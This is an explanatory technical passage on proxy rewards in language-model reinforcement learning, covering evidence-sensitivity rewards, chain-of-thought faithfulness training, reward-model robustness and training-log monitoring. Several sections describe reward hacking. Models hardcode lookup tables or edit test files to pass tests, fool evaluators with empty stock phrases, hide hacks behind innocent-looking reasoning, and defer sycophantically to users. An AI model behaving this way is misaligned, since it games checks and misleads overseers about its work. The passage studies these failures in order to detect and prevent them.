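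Low entropy doesn't guarantee good perception either. A model that confidently answers "7" with the full diagram and "1" with the masked one has low entropy in both cases and a very large divergence. It would score just as well on this term if it confidently misread the full diagram, because only checking against the answer key rewards a correct reading.

### Comparing the evidence with other regions

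Masking most of a picture shows that an answer depends on something in it, which could be the background. *Evidence-RL* (2026) masks one region at a time. For a response $y$, the sensitivity to a region $\Omega$ is the fall in log-probability when the software removes that region's information:

$$s(\Omega) = \ln \pi(y\mid I,q) - \ln \pi(y\mid I_{\setminus\Omega},q)$$

The software calculates this for the region that supposedly contains the evidence, and for three other regions of the same size that barely overlap it. The *margin* compares the evidence region's sensitivity with the mean and standard deviation of the other three:

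$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s_{\text{evidence}} - \text{mean}(s_{\text{other}})}{\text{std}(s_{\text{other}})}\right)$$

(The formula in the paper also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The function tanh keeps the margin between −1 and 1. The reward then multiplies a score for correctness, $R_{\text{ans}}$, by a factor that depends on the margin, and adds a small bonus or penalty:

$$R = R_{\text{ans}}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m$$

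Suppose masking each of the three other regions lowers the log-probability of a response by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.33. If masking the evidence lowers the log-probability by 0.9, the margin is tanh(0.3/0.33) = 0.73. With a correctness score of 0.7, the reward is 0.77. If masking the evidence lowers the log-probability by only 0.5, the margin is −0.30 and the reward is almost zero, although the answer is equally correct.

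In one example from the paper, two responses correctly answer 4 to a question about wheels. The first assumes that a sedan has two wheels in front and two behind, and receives a reward of 0.11. The second counts one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare, and receives 0.78. A reward based only on the final answer would be the same for both.

This design makes PAPO's exploit harder. If a policy becomes fragile whenever part of a picture disappears, its sensitivity to all four regions increases, and much of that increase cancels out in the margin. The margin is capped, and a wrong answer can earn little more than 0.1 from it. GRPO also uses the result as a fixed score and doesn't follow its gradient. But a policy could still increase its margin by becoming fragile specifically when the evidence region is missing.

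Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a tiny difference, as it does in GRPO. If masking the other regions causes drops of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, a drop of 0.55 for the evidence region gives a margin of almost 1. With only three comparison regions, a spread this small can easily occur by chance.

### How well the margin finds the evidence

*Evidence-RL* uses object boxes from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, as its evidence regions. People drew these boxes to mark objects, without any particular question in mind, so a box may miss the relevant detail. On counting questions, masking the object box had a larger effect than masking other regions 63.4% of the time. On questions about whether an object is present, the figure was 55.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

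The signal depends on the choice of region. Using a random object box as the supposed evidence reduced the mean margin across seven kinds of task from 0.268 to 0.015. Replacing the whole picture with a blank one reduced the counting figure from 63.4% to 40.4%.

The method of masking mattered less. *Evidence-RL* masks a region by replacing the model's internal representation of it with the average of the surrounding area. This reached an AUROC of 0.669 in a test of how well the signal discriminates, compared with 0.641 when the replacement was zeros and 0.629 when it was random noise. All three scores are modest, so many individual rewards must be misleading.

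The researchers then compared several methods on Qwen3.5-9B, training with each for 2,000 steps on the same 15,314 examples. The table shows average accuracy over nine benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Answer key only | 61.2% |
| PAPO | 41.1% |
| *Evidence-RL* | 73.8% |

In this comparison, the PAPO-trained model fell into repetitive loops, and 58% of its responses hit the 24,000-token limit. But PAPO's behaviour varies between models. A published PAPO model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 63.8% on the same benchmarks, above the base model's 61.2% and below *Evidence-RL*'s 67.1%.

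The size of *Evidence-RL*'s lead on Qwen3.5-9B should also be treated with caution. The control run, trained with only an answer key, scored 36.0% on MMMU, a test with college-level questions, while the untrained model scored 66.2%. A 30-point drop suggests that something went wrong in the control run, perhaps in how the model presented its answers. The untrained model also scored oddly low on HallusionBench, with 47.2% compared with 65.4% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On Qwen3-VL-8B, *Evidence-RL* improved average accuracy over the base model by only 1.3 points.

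### Shortening the explanation to raise the margin

The version of *Evidence-RL* in these comparisons scores only the final answer. Another version averaged the margin over every token of the explanation. It got a higher training reward (0.259, compared with −0.009), but its explanations on counting questions averaged only 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the answer-only version. When asked how many beds were in a picture, it wrote "The beds/2", while the answer-only version described a loft bed with another bed below it and counted two.

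As with averaged token entropy, the policy raises its reward by cutting low-scoring words. Here, those are connecting words such as "therefore" that don't depend much on the picture. Scoring only the answer removes this incentive.

The damage was mostly to the explanations, which nearly disappeared. Accuracy scores alone would have shown little sign of this. The version with short explanations still improved average accuracy by 10.6 points over the untrained model, compared with 11.3 for the answer-only version. It also did better on FREAK, a test with pictures that contradict common expectations.

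### Measuring support for the correct answer

Both PAPO and *Evidence-RL* measure how evidence affects whatever the policy wrote. *CARE-3D* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how evidence affects the probability of the correct answer. Its questions are about scanned rooms viewed from a particular position, such as which object is at the viewer's two o'clock.

The model first calls one of four tools. Depending on the tool, it gets back a ranked list of objects, the objects' positions in the room, their directions and distances from the viewer, or a picture of the requested object. The model reads the result and answers. Before reinforcement learning, it often ignored this evidence. Of 317 wrong answers, 103 stayed the same when Hu and colleagues replaced the tool's result with a fixed placeholder.

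*Evidence Gain* compares the probability of the correct answer with and without the result:

$$EG = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left[\ln\pi(y_k^*\mid x,a,e)-\ln\pi(y_k^*\mid x,a,e_{\text{mask}})\right]$$

Here, $y^*$ is the correct answer, which has $L$ tokens, and $y_k^*$ is its $k$-th token, scored given the tokens before it. The question is $x$, the tool request is $a$, the returned evidence is $e$, and the placeholder is $e_{\text{mask}}$. The calculation requires an answer key. It leaves out the policy's reasoning because the reasoning might already state the conclusion, which would hide the effect of removing the evidence.

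Suppose the correct answer is "sofa", and the model assigns it a probability of 0.1 when the evidence is missing. Directions from the viewer raise the probability to 0.6, a list of objects raises it to 0.15, and a picture of the wrong object lowers it to 0.05. The gains in log probability are 1.79, 0.41 and −0.69. The software standardises these gains within the group and maps them to values between 0 and 1, which gives 0.78, 0.48 and 0.24. These values have a weight of 0.2 in the total reward, compared with 1.2 for the answer during most of training.

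The group comparison protects against an exploit in which the policy increases its gains by getting worse at answering without evidence. This would raise the gains for every rollout on that question by a similar amount, and standardising would remove most of the increase. A request usually has to return more useful evidence to get a higher reward than the other rollouts.

Hu and colleagues also made two of every eight rollouts use tools that the policy had rarely chosen for that question, so that training could compare them. The table shows the effect of each part on Qwen3-VL-4B. MSQA and Beacon3D are sets of questions about 3D scenes, and the strict Beacon3D score requires correct answers to every question about an object.

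| Training | MSQA | Beacon3D, strict |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 58.1 | 21.2 |
| Plus rewards for answer and format | 62.6 | 22.9 |
| Plus Evidence Gain | 63.2 | 25.4 |
| Plus rarely used tools, without Evidence Gain | 64.7 | 23.7 |
| Plus both | 65.7 | 25.7 |

Evidence Gain had little effect on MSQA, where trying more tools mattered more. Its clearest benefit was on the strict Beacon3D score.

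The scores depended heavily on what replaced the evidence in the comparison. When Hu and colleagues used random tokens instead of a fixed placeholder, the full method scored 62.2 on MSQA and 13.9 on strict Beacon3D. When they used the result from a different tool, the scores fell to 21.2 and 2.1. This may be because another tool can return much of the same information, so the difference no longer measures how useful the original evidence was.

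### Depending on the right region and misreading it

Suppose a model misreads a speed limit sign in a photo as 60 when it shows 80, and gives "60" a probability of 0.9. Masking the sign lowers this probability to 0.1, so the log-probability drops by 2.2. Masking other parts of the photo barely changes it. The margin is close to 1, as it would be if the model had read the sign correctly with the same confidence.

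The table applies *Evidence-RL*'s formula to three possible responses, assuming a correctness score of 0.7 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Response | Margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the sign and answers 80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Misreads the sign and answers 60 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Guesses 80 from the type of road | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The correct reading earns by far the most, but the misreading earns more than the correct guess. *Evidence-RL* describes correctness as the dominant influence on training, which is true only when the correct response also depends on the evidence region. If a group contained no correct reading, training could favour the misreading over the guess.

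The paper also gives an example of a highly rewarded response that contradicts itself. The question is how many coloured elements on a fruit sticker are not blue, and three responses answer 2. The one with the highest reward, 0.92, lists three colours as its evidence (orange, white and black). Another lists orange and green, which matches its count, but gets a reward of only 0.57. A response that depends strongly on the sticker may still describe or count the colours incorrectly.

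Sensitivity to the image can also be undesirable when a question doesn't require it. *Evidence-RL* describes a ScienceQA question, shown with a blank image, that asks whether a cement truck's mass is 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The untrained model correctly chose 20 tons, but the trained model replied that it could not tell from the image. The researchers see this as the intended behaviour, although general knowledge is enough to answer the question. The effect doesn't seem to extend to questions without images, since accuracy across eight text-only benchmarks fell by only 0.27 points on average. Models trained with PAPO also did about as well as those trained with plain GRPO when Wang and colleagues attached random-noise images to text questions.

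Evidence Gain handles the road sign better because it measures whether the sign makes "80" more likely. A model that misreads the sign as 60 would get little or no gain. But the low score could mean either that the tool returned poor evidence or that the model misread good evidence. Hu and colleagues measured these errors separately on 1,369 validation questions. After training with their full method, cases where the model consulted the wrong object or region fell from 37.3% to 29.0%, and cases where it misinterpreted the evidence fell from 9.8% to 4.5%.

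In another test, the returned evidence was edited so that the correct answer changed. Accuracy fell from 49.7% on the original evidence to 43.4% on the edited evidence for the model with only supervised training, and from 56.8% to 55.9% for the CARE-3D model. This tests correct use of the evidence better than masking does, because the model has to produce a particular new answer.

### Explanations that let another model predict the answer

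Sensitivity rewards can also apply to written reasoning, usually called a *chain of thought*. A chain is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One test is whether someone who reads the chain can predict how the model would answer a changed question. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned this test into a training method:

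1. Create two versions of a question. In the main experiments, one contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and the other doesn't.
2. Let the model answer both versions.
3. Show a second model, called the simulator, the version with the cue and the first model's reasoning and answer. Ask it to predict the first model's answer to the version without the cue.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence more accurately, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator succeed.
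5. Train the model to make the successful chains more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely, then repeat the process.

For example, a user describes eating her husband's donut, asks if it was really a big deal, and says she thinks the answer is no. The model answers "no" with her opinion in the prompt and "yes" without it. Before training, the chain of thought doesn't mention her opinion. After training, it contains arguments for "yes" followed by a statement that the model will adjust its response to match her view, so the simulator can predict how removing her opinion changes the answer.

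The method doesn't penalise the model for following the cue. A trained model may defer to users and professors as much as before, provided that the deference is explicit in its reasoning.

A simulator might also predict correctly without the reasoning. Hase and Potts therefore use a second, *outcome-only* simulator, which receives the question and answer but not the reasoning. The reasoning counts as helpful if only the simulator that received it was right, and harmful if only the outcome-only simulator was right. Helpful and harmful examples get different weights in training.

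This baseline prevented a mistaken conclusion in experiments with more general changes, such as asking the same question about different entities. Prediction accuracy rose on two tests, one about everyday ethics and one about law, but the outcome-only simulator improved too. The model's answers had become easier to predict, so the gains didn't come from better explanations. On two other tests, the chain's contribution grew, but only from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points on one and from 1.5 to 3.0 on the other.

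### Results on unseen cues

The results were much stronger when the change was a cue. Hase and Potts measured them with the G-mean, which multiplies the share of influenced answers that the simulator correctly identifies by the same share for uninfluenced answers, then takes the square root. A simulator that never identifies an answer as influenced scores zero, even if influence is rare.

On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. On general-knowledge questions with kinds of cue that the model had not seen in training, the G-mean reached 81%. Reinforcement learning without the rewriting step plateaued around 67% and lengthened the chains from an average of 137 words to 187.

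The model's success on unseen cues suggests that it learned more than stock phrases for the six training cues. But it did much worse with cues that argued against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. After training on these dissuading cues, Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for persuading cues. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on cues and training on more general changes. The model seems to have learned to report some kinds of influence, but not to explain itself in general.

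### Can a chain help without describing the real reasoning?

A chain can help the simulator without describing how the model reached its answer. The simulator needs only the model's answer to the other version of the question, which a chain could provide by ending with "without the user's opinion, I would answer yes". If that prediction is right, the chain earns full credit, even if everything before it is invented.

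This could happen in practice because the prompt for the rewriting step tells the model to state explicitly that the cue influenced it. The model may learn to add such a statement whenever it has followed a cue. In the donut example, the statement accurately describes the model's behaviour, since removing the opinion changes the answer. But the comparison doesn't test whether the model considered the moral arguments first and then deferred to the opinion, as described in its chain of thought.

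A monitor may only need a truthful statement of what influenced the answer to detect sycophancy. The reasoning steps also matter when checking a proof or a medical decision, and testing them would require changing the chain of thought itself and seeing whether the answer changes.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, include this test in a definition with three requirements:

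- **Sufficiency.** The chain contains enough information to determine the answer.
- **Completeness.** Once the chain is known, the prompt provides almost no further information about the answer.
- **Necessity.** Changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain that ends with a correct prediction about the donut question could be sufficient without being necessary if the prompt alone determined the model's answer.

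Jia and colleagues' attempts to measure these properties give another reason to distrust masked divergences. They compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to outside judges, Qwen3-8B's chains acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's did so 54.3% of the time. Jia and colleagues then measured how much each model's answers diverged when it was blocked from using its chain. This masked divergence ranked the two models in the wrong order. Gradient-based measures, which estimate how small changes to the prompt or chain would affect the answer, ranked them correctly.

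### Making hacking visible in code repair

Jia and colleagues change the update but keep the same reward, and they don't use a simulator. Their training strengthens the route from the prompt through the reasoning chain to the answer and weakens the direct route from prompt to answer. One version blocks the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during the update. Another computes the answer as usual but removes the gradient through those attention connections.

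Jia and colleagues tested this on code repair with Google's Gemma 3 models. The model receives faulty code and a set of visible tests, and it earns a reward when its new code passes those tests. It can cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs while its chain of thought describes an ordinary search for the bug. They report that their training made reward hacking more transparent in the chain of thought.

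That helps anyone monitoring the model, but it doesn't remove the hack. A lookup table that passes the visible tests still earns the full reward, whether or not the chain mentions it. Penalising chains that mention a lookup table could teach the policy to stop mentioning it. To make honest repairs earn more than the lookup table, the designer would have to change what earns the reward, for example by adding tests the model can't see.

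## Which proxy errors do harm, and how to catch them

Visible tests may give the right result for nearly every program an honest coder writes and still pass a lookup table. Honest coders rarely write programs like that, so these errors barely lower the tests' average accuracy, but training against the tests can make such programs common.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a proxy scores 99% of a model's ordinary outputs correctly but overrates the other 1%, scoring them above all the rest. It looks very accurate on a random sample. But if we draw 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score, we keep an overrated output 63% of the time, because the chance that none of the 100 is overrated is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. With 500 draws, we keep an overrated output 99% of the time.

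The opposite error does much less harm. If the proxy underrates 1% of good outputs, the software will usually find another good one among the remaining 99%. This is why researchers worry most about an *optimistic proxy*, which on average scores outputs above their true reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue that most of the examples in a well-known catalogue of reward hacking are cases of overoptimism.

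Optimism does harm only when the proxy overrates some outputs relative to others, which is what selection error measures. As Wahi points out, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward is wrong about every output but still ranks them all correctly. GRPO would subtract the constant along with the group's mean.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Even a wrong ranking doesn't always do harm. Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on training in a simplified model with one prompt, a fixed list of answers and exact gradients. Each answer has a logit, a number that the model converts into a probability. In the simplest case, training changes an answer's logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward.

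The table uses the reward levels from one of their experiments, with starting probabilities chosen for illustration. The last column shows what happens if the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Logit change, true reward | Logit change, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.02 | 1 | +0.018 | +0.039 |
| Mediocre | 0.60 | 0.8 | +0.408 | −0.024 |
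| Bad | 0.38 | −1 | −0.426 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the policy's average is 0.12. The best answer has the largest advantage, 0.88, but the policy gives it so rarely that its logit hardly moves. The mediocre answer's logit rises more than twenty times as fast, so the best answer's probability falls. According to the equations, it drops to around 0.1% and takes several thousand units of training time to reach 50%. With the faulty proxy, it reaches 50% in about 19 units. The error therefore helps, and Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer starts out rare enough.

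The benefit comes late, however. After 10 units, the policy trained on the true reward has reached an average true reward of about 0.7, while the policy trained on the proxy is still near 0.1. If training stopped there, the same error would look harmful.

Other errors in this example fall into different categories:

| Error in the proxy | Category | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The bad answer gets −0.5 instead of −1 | Benign | Its reward is still below average, so it keeps losing probability |
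| An extremely rare answer gets the wrong reward | Benign | It hardly affects the updates while it stays rare |
| The mediocre answer gets −1 | Beneficial | The policy doesn't stall on it |
| The bad answer gets 0.8 | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| The bad answer outscores the best one | Harmful | The policy can settle on it for good |

The proof behind the second row only covers answers whose starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. In the simplest case, with the largest possible reward error, that probability must be below about one in 2.2 million to guarantee that the error shifts the policy by at most 1% over a single unit of time. The bound is probably very loose, but a rare error can still matter. In Lu and colleagues' two-token example, the wrong answer that eventually took over started at a probability of 1%.

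When majority voting produces a wrong pseudo-label, it gives the maximum reward to a wrong answer that the policy already prefers, which is the most harmful combination in the table. However, the theory covers only one prompt, so it leaves out the interactions between questions that, according to Wilson and colleagues, can make wrong votes useful.

Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust ranking accuracy, a measure for grading reward models that counts an error whenever the model prefers the worse of two outputs. Their version ignores the error if the worse output still scores below the policy's average. For example, if the reward model gives the worse output 0.3 and the better one 0.2, and the policy averages 0.5, training would discourage both outputs anyway.

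They tested the measure by training four small language models against 13 reward models each. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so even a measure designed around the policy is a weak substitute for a training run.

The theory also applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once, giving it either 0.5 for each constraint it satisfied or 1 only if it satisfied both. When the model started out much better at one constraint, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, whereas it could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it was about equally likely to satisfy each constraint at the start, either reward tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit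 succeeded.

### One flaw, three ways to exploit it

An optimiser can exploit a proxy by changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, or editing its prompt. Wahi compares these three routes.

If a phrase makes a judge accept any answer and the model writes it once in 10,000 outputs, a system that picks the best of 16 outputs will have the phrase available in only 0.16% of calls. A training run with 64 problems per step, eight rollouts per problem and 500 steps draws 256,000 rollouts. At the original rate, about 26 of them would contain the phrase, and each time the update would make it more likely. A prompt editor could put the phrase into nearly every answer by adding one instruction.

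Picking the best of $n$ outputs moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 nats for 100 outputs, and it can't return anything the original model wouldn't write. Prompt changes have no comparable limit, because one new line can change behaviour completely while a new page may change almost nothing. But people can read a prompt, compare it with the previous version and restore the old one, which is much harder with weights.

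Wahi's example of prompt exploitation comes from a system in commercial use. An edited prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. One incident can't establish which route is the most dangerous in general, and the paper reports no new experiments with language models. Wahi argues that no general ranking exists, since a small change can be enough if the flaw lies close to the model's ordinary behaviour.

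A defence against reward hacking in training may not work for prompt editing. A KL penalty limits how far training moves the model's outputs, whereas a limit on the length of a prompt edit restricts only the prompt's text, so the outputs can still change by any amount.

### Perturbing an answer to test the scorer

Invariance and sensitivity rewards test whether a policy responds properly to changes in its input. The same idea can test the scorer. A *stress test* of this kind edits an answer and checks whether the score follows its content or its form:

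1. Collect answers from the policy, including late checkpoints, and record their scores.
2. Change the form of each answer without changing its content, for example by adding headings or a confident closing line.
3. Damage the content without changing the form, for example by replacing an addition with a subtraction.
4. Check that each edit did what it was supposed to do.
5. Score the edited answers and compare.

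The table applies this to the problem about Ann's and Ben's apples, whose answer is 16. The scores are invented.

| Version of the answer | Sound scorer | Weak scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Polished and right | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Plain and wrong | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Polished and wrong | 0.16 | 0.84 |

Both scorers rate the right answer higher when the form is the same, so both would pass an accuracy test on matched pairs. But when the edits are combined, the weak scorer rates a polished wrong answer above a plain right one. A policy trained against it could gain more reward from polish (0.18) than from correct arithmetic (0.04).

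A tester can also turn known exploits into edits. For example, appending an easy, unrelated problem with its solution would have exposed the reward models that gave full marks for the second solution. But someone has to think of the edit first. Using answers from late checkpoints helps, since the policy may already have found an exploit that nobody anticipated.

Step 4 takes most of the labour. A language model usually makes the edits, and if it accidentally changes the content, a sound scorer looks faulty. Two edits to each of 200 answers at five checkpoints make 2,000 edits. Checking them all by hand, at one minute each, would take 33 hours. Checking a random 100 takes under two hours, but if 10 are invalid, the true rate of invalid edits could be from about 5% to 18%. A difference between scorers smaller than that may come from bad edits.

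The precision of a hacking detector, meaning the share of its alarms that are correct, also depends on how common hacking is. For example, a detector might catch 80% of hacked outputs and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If 200 of 1,000 outputs are hacked, it raises 160 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so its precision is 80%. If only 20 are hacked, it raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so its precision is about 25%. A detector that performs well on a benchmark full of hacks will therefore be much less precise early in training, when hacks are rare and a warning would be most useful.

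*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods of detecting reward hacking in a coding environment where agents could easily hardcode the expected outputs or edit the test files. A language model judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases, and held-out tests added little. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the judge's verdict would make a good reward, because training a policy on the verdict would reward any unclear cases the judge missed.

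### How easily could a reward change sign?

Another kind of perturbation changes the reward model instead of the answer. In GRPO, the sign of a rollout's advantage determines whether an update makes that rollout more or less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the smallest change to the reward model that would flip that sign.

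A typical reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers $h$, called features, then multiplies them by a list of weights $w$ and adds up the results. If $\bar h$ is the average of the features over the group, the advantage of rollout $j$ (before any division by the standard deviation) is

$$A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$$

Changing the weights by $\delta$ changes this advantage by $\delta\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, which can't exceed the length of $\delta$ times the length of $h_j-\bar h$. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

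$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

Two rollouts can have the same advantage and very different values of $\Delta$. If both have an advantage of 0.5, but the first is at distance 1 from the group average and the second is at distance 5, their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.1. The second rollout differs from the average mostly in ways that the reward model gives no weight to, so a small change in the weights could turn its reward into a penalty.

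Ono and colleagues then multiply each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error they want to guard against. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the first rollout keeps 60% of its advantage. The second gets a factor of −1, so training discourages it. The method therefore reverses the sign of some advantages, although they describe it as down-weighting fragile rollouts. They set $\epsilon$ from the values of $\Delta$ in each batch, and in one experiment this reversed the sign for 40% of the rollouts.

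The table shows how often a larger model preferred the trained policy's output to a reference written by a person. Dr.GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and task | Before | Dr.GRPO | Sign-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
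| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

On the instruction tasks, plain Dr.GRPO made both models worse than before reinforcement learning, but with the weighting, both improved. On summaries, the weighting made the most difference for the smallest model. For the 1.5B model, another method, which changes how the reward model is trained, did better than both plain and weighted Dr.GRPO, with 78.3%.

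In the same experiments, as the Pythia policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current outputs fell towards chance (50%) while the proxy reward kept rising. With the weighting, accuracy stayed around 60%.

The method still needs a large enough KL penalty, since both versions collapsed with a coefficient of 0.001. It also measures only whether a sign is fragile, so it can miss a sign that is stable but wrong. If the reward model had learned to score answers higher for citing professors, an answer that stood out mainly for its citations would have a large $\Delta$ and keep most of its advantage. Self-certainty and majority voting have no separate reward weights to perturb, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, though it could apply to a reward model trained on ICM's labels.

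### Asking an evaluator whether the answer is correct

Correct labels can catch an error that no amount of perturbing reveals, and it may not take many of them. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained models on an evaluator's replies to general questions such as "Is the answer correct?" The evaluator can be the policy itself, a frozen model or several models together. It sees the problem, the solution and the final answer, and the software reads off the probability that its reply is "Yes". With several evaluators $j$ and questions $k$, the reward is

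$$r=\sum_j v_j\sum_k w_k\ln p_{j,k}$$

where $p_{j,k}$ is the probability of the desired reply, and $v_j$ and $w_k$ are weights that the designer chooses.

The logarithm penalises rejection heavily. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.3 to the reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.1. The method subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small reward differences between answers the evaluator already accepts stay small.

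Qwen3-4B-Base, acting as its own evaluator, at first improved from about 30% to over 90% on GSM8K, closely matching a run that used the answer key. When Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond the point where accuracy levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or they repeated the final answer again and again. With frozen SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 models as evaluators, accuracy began to decline even in the shorter runs.

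Averaging four evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average log-probability is −1.23, compared with −0.11 if all four give 0.9. One evaluator giving "Yes" such a low probability should have been enough to keep the empty phrases from getting a high reward, so most of the evaluators must have shared the weakness.

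A few correct answers helped much more. Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the right answer for a fraction of the training problems and left the rest unchanged. Accuracy stayed stable with 10% of problems labelled and declined only slightly with 1%, which is about 75 of GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems.

They suggest that the labels keep the evaluator's notion of correctness stable. Another explanation is that once the empty phrases earn a "Yes" for any answer, right and wrong answers get the same reward on the unlabelled problems. Training would then favour right answers because only the labelled problems still consistently reward them over wrong ones. If so, the phrases might persist in the labelled runs even though accuracy holds up. The result also comes from one model on easy problems with short answers, so 1% may not be enough elsewhere.

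Early stopping also avoids the collapse, but it needs labels too, and it leaves the evaluator as easy to fool as before.

The question the evaluator is asked can matter as much as the labels. In another experiment, the policy saw the correct answer alongside each training problem, then a random wrong answer at test time. Training with the answer key taught the policy to justify whatever answer it had seen, and so did asking the evaluator whether the answer was correct. When the evaluator judged whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, the policy got over 80% of the test problems right despite the wrong hints.

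### Where to spend the labels

When only a few outputs can be labelled, choosing those with the highest proxy scores may reveal more overrated outputs than choosing at random. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are overrated and all 20 are among the 50 with the highest proxy scores. Labelling those 50 would find all 20, while labelling 50 at random would find one on average.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar idea to repair a proxy. They train a policy on the proxy, then ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. If people prefer the reference policy but the proxy doesn't rank it higher, they learn a correction to the proxy. They favour lowering the score of the rejected behaviour over raising the score of the preferred one, and they leave the proxy unchanged where it already matches people's preferences. They then repeat the process with the corrected reward,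 so the next comparisons target whatever errors the new policy exploits.

Correcting a proxy reward this way needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But the tests used simulated control tasks, where a person can write a sensible proxy and a few corrections may be enough to fix it. Self-certainty isn't designed to describe a task, so its errors may be too widespread for a few corrections to fix.

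Labels on the highest-scoring outputs also give a biased estimate of the proxy's overall accuracy. For monitoring, a run needs a separate set of labeled outputs, sampled at random and never used in training.

### Reading a training log

The table shows an invented run with a majority-vote reward, consistent with the collapses that Shafayat et al. and He et al. describe. The monitoring set has 200 labelled problems, with eight rollouts each.

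| Step | Proxy reward | Reward accuracy | Entropy (nats) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 78% | 0.60 | 950 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 84% | 0.35 | 640 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 81% | 0.30 | 620 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 72% | 0.29 | 610 |
| 400 | 0.93 | 35% | 0.55 | 700 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 4% | 1.80 | 1,900 |

Much of the 78% reward accuracy at step 0 consists of lucky hits, which is why it looks high for an untrained model. The majority answer may be correct on fewer than 40% of problems, so that share is worth logging too.

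By step 100, the reward and reward accuracy have both risen, while entropy and length have fallen sharply. The model has probably just stopped rambling and begun to give readable answers, though the drops in entropy and length might look like the start of a collapse.

At step 200, reward accuracy is down three points. With 200 problems, the standard error of each figure is between two and three points, so the drop could easily be chance. It makes sense to save the checkpoint and measure more often.

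At **step 300**, reward accuracy is 12 points below its peak, about three times the standard error of the difference. This is the first clear warning. Entropy and length have hardly changed since step 200, and the proxy reward does not indicate a problem. With only 50 labelled problems, the standard error would be twice as large, and the same drop would still be ambiguous.

At step 400, the reward has made its largest jump since the first 100 steps, which someone without labels might mistake for a breakthrough. Entropy has started to rise but is still below its starting value, so an alarm set to trigger above that value would not go off.

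At step 500, every rollout gives the same answer to every problem. All four signals look abnormal, but the policy is already useless. Reward accuracy still hasn't fallen to the 1% that defines the Model Collapse Step.

The order could change with a different reward. In Joarder and colleagues' Intuitor run on the 1.5B model, entropy fell almost to zero while accuracy was still near its peak, so entropy would have given an earlier warning than accuracy. An alarm for low entropy would have worked in that run but not in this one. A better rule is to investigate any sudden change in entropy or length, in either direction, by reading a few dozen outputs and checking the labelled set.

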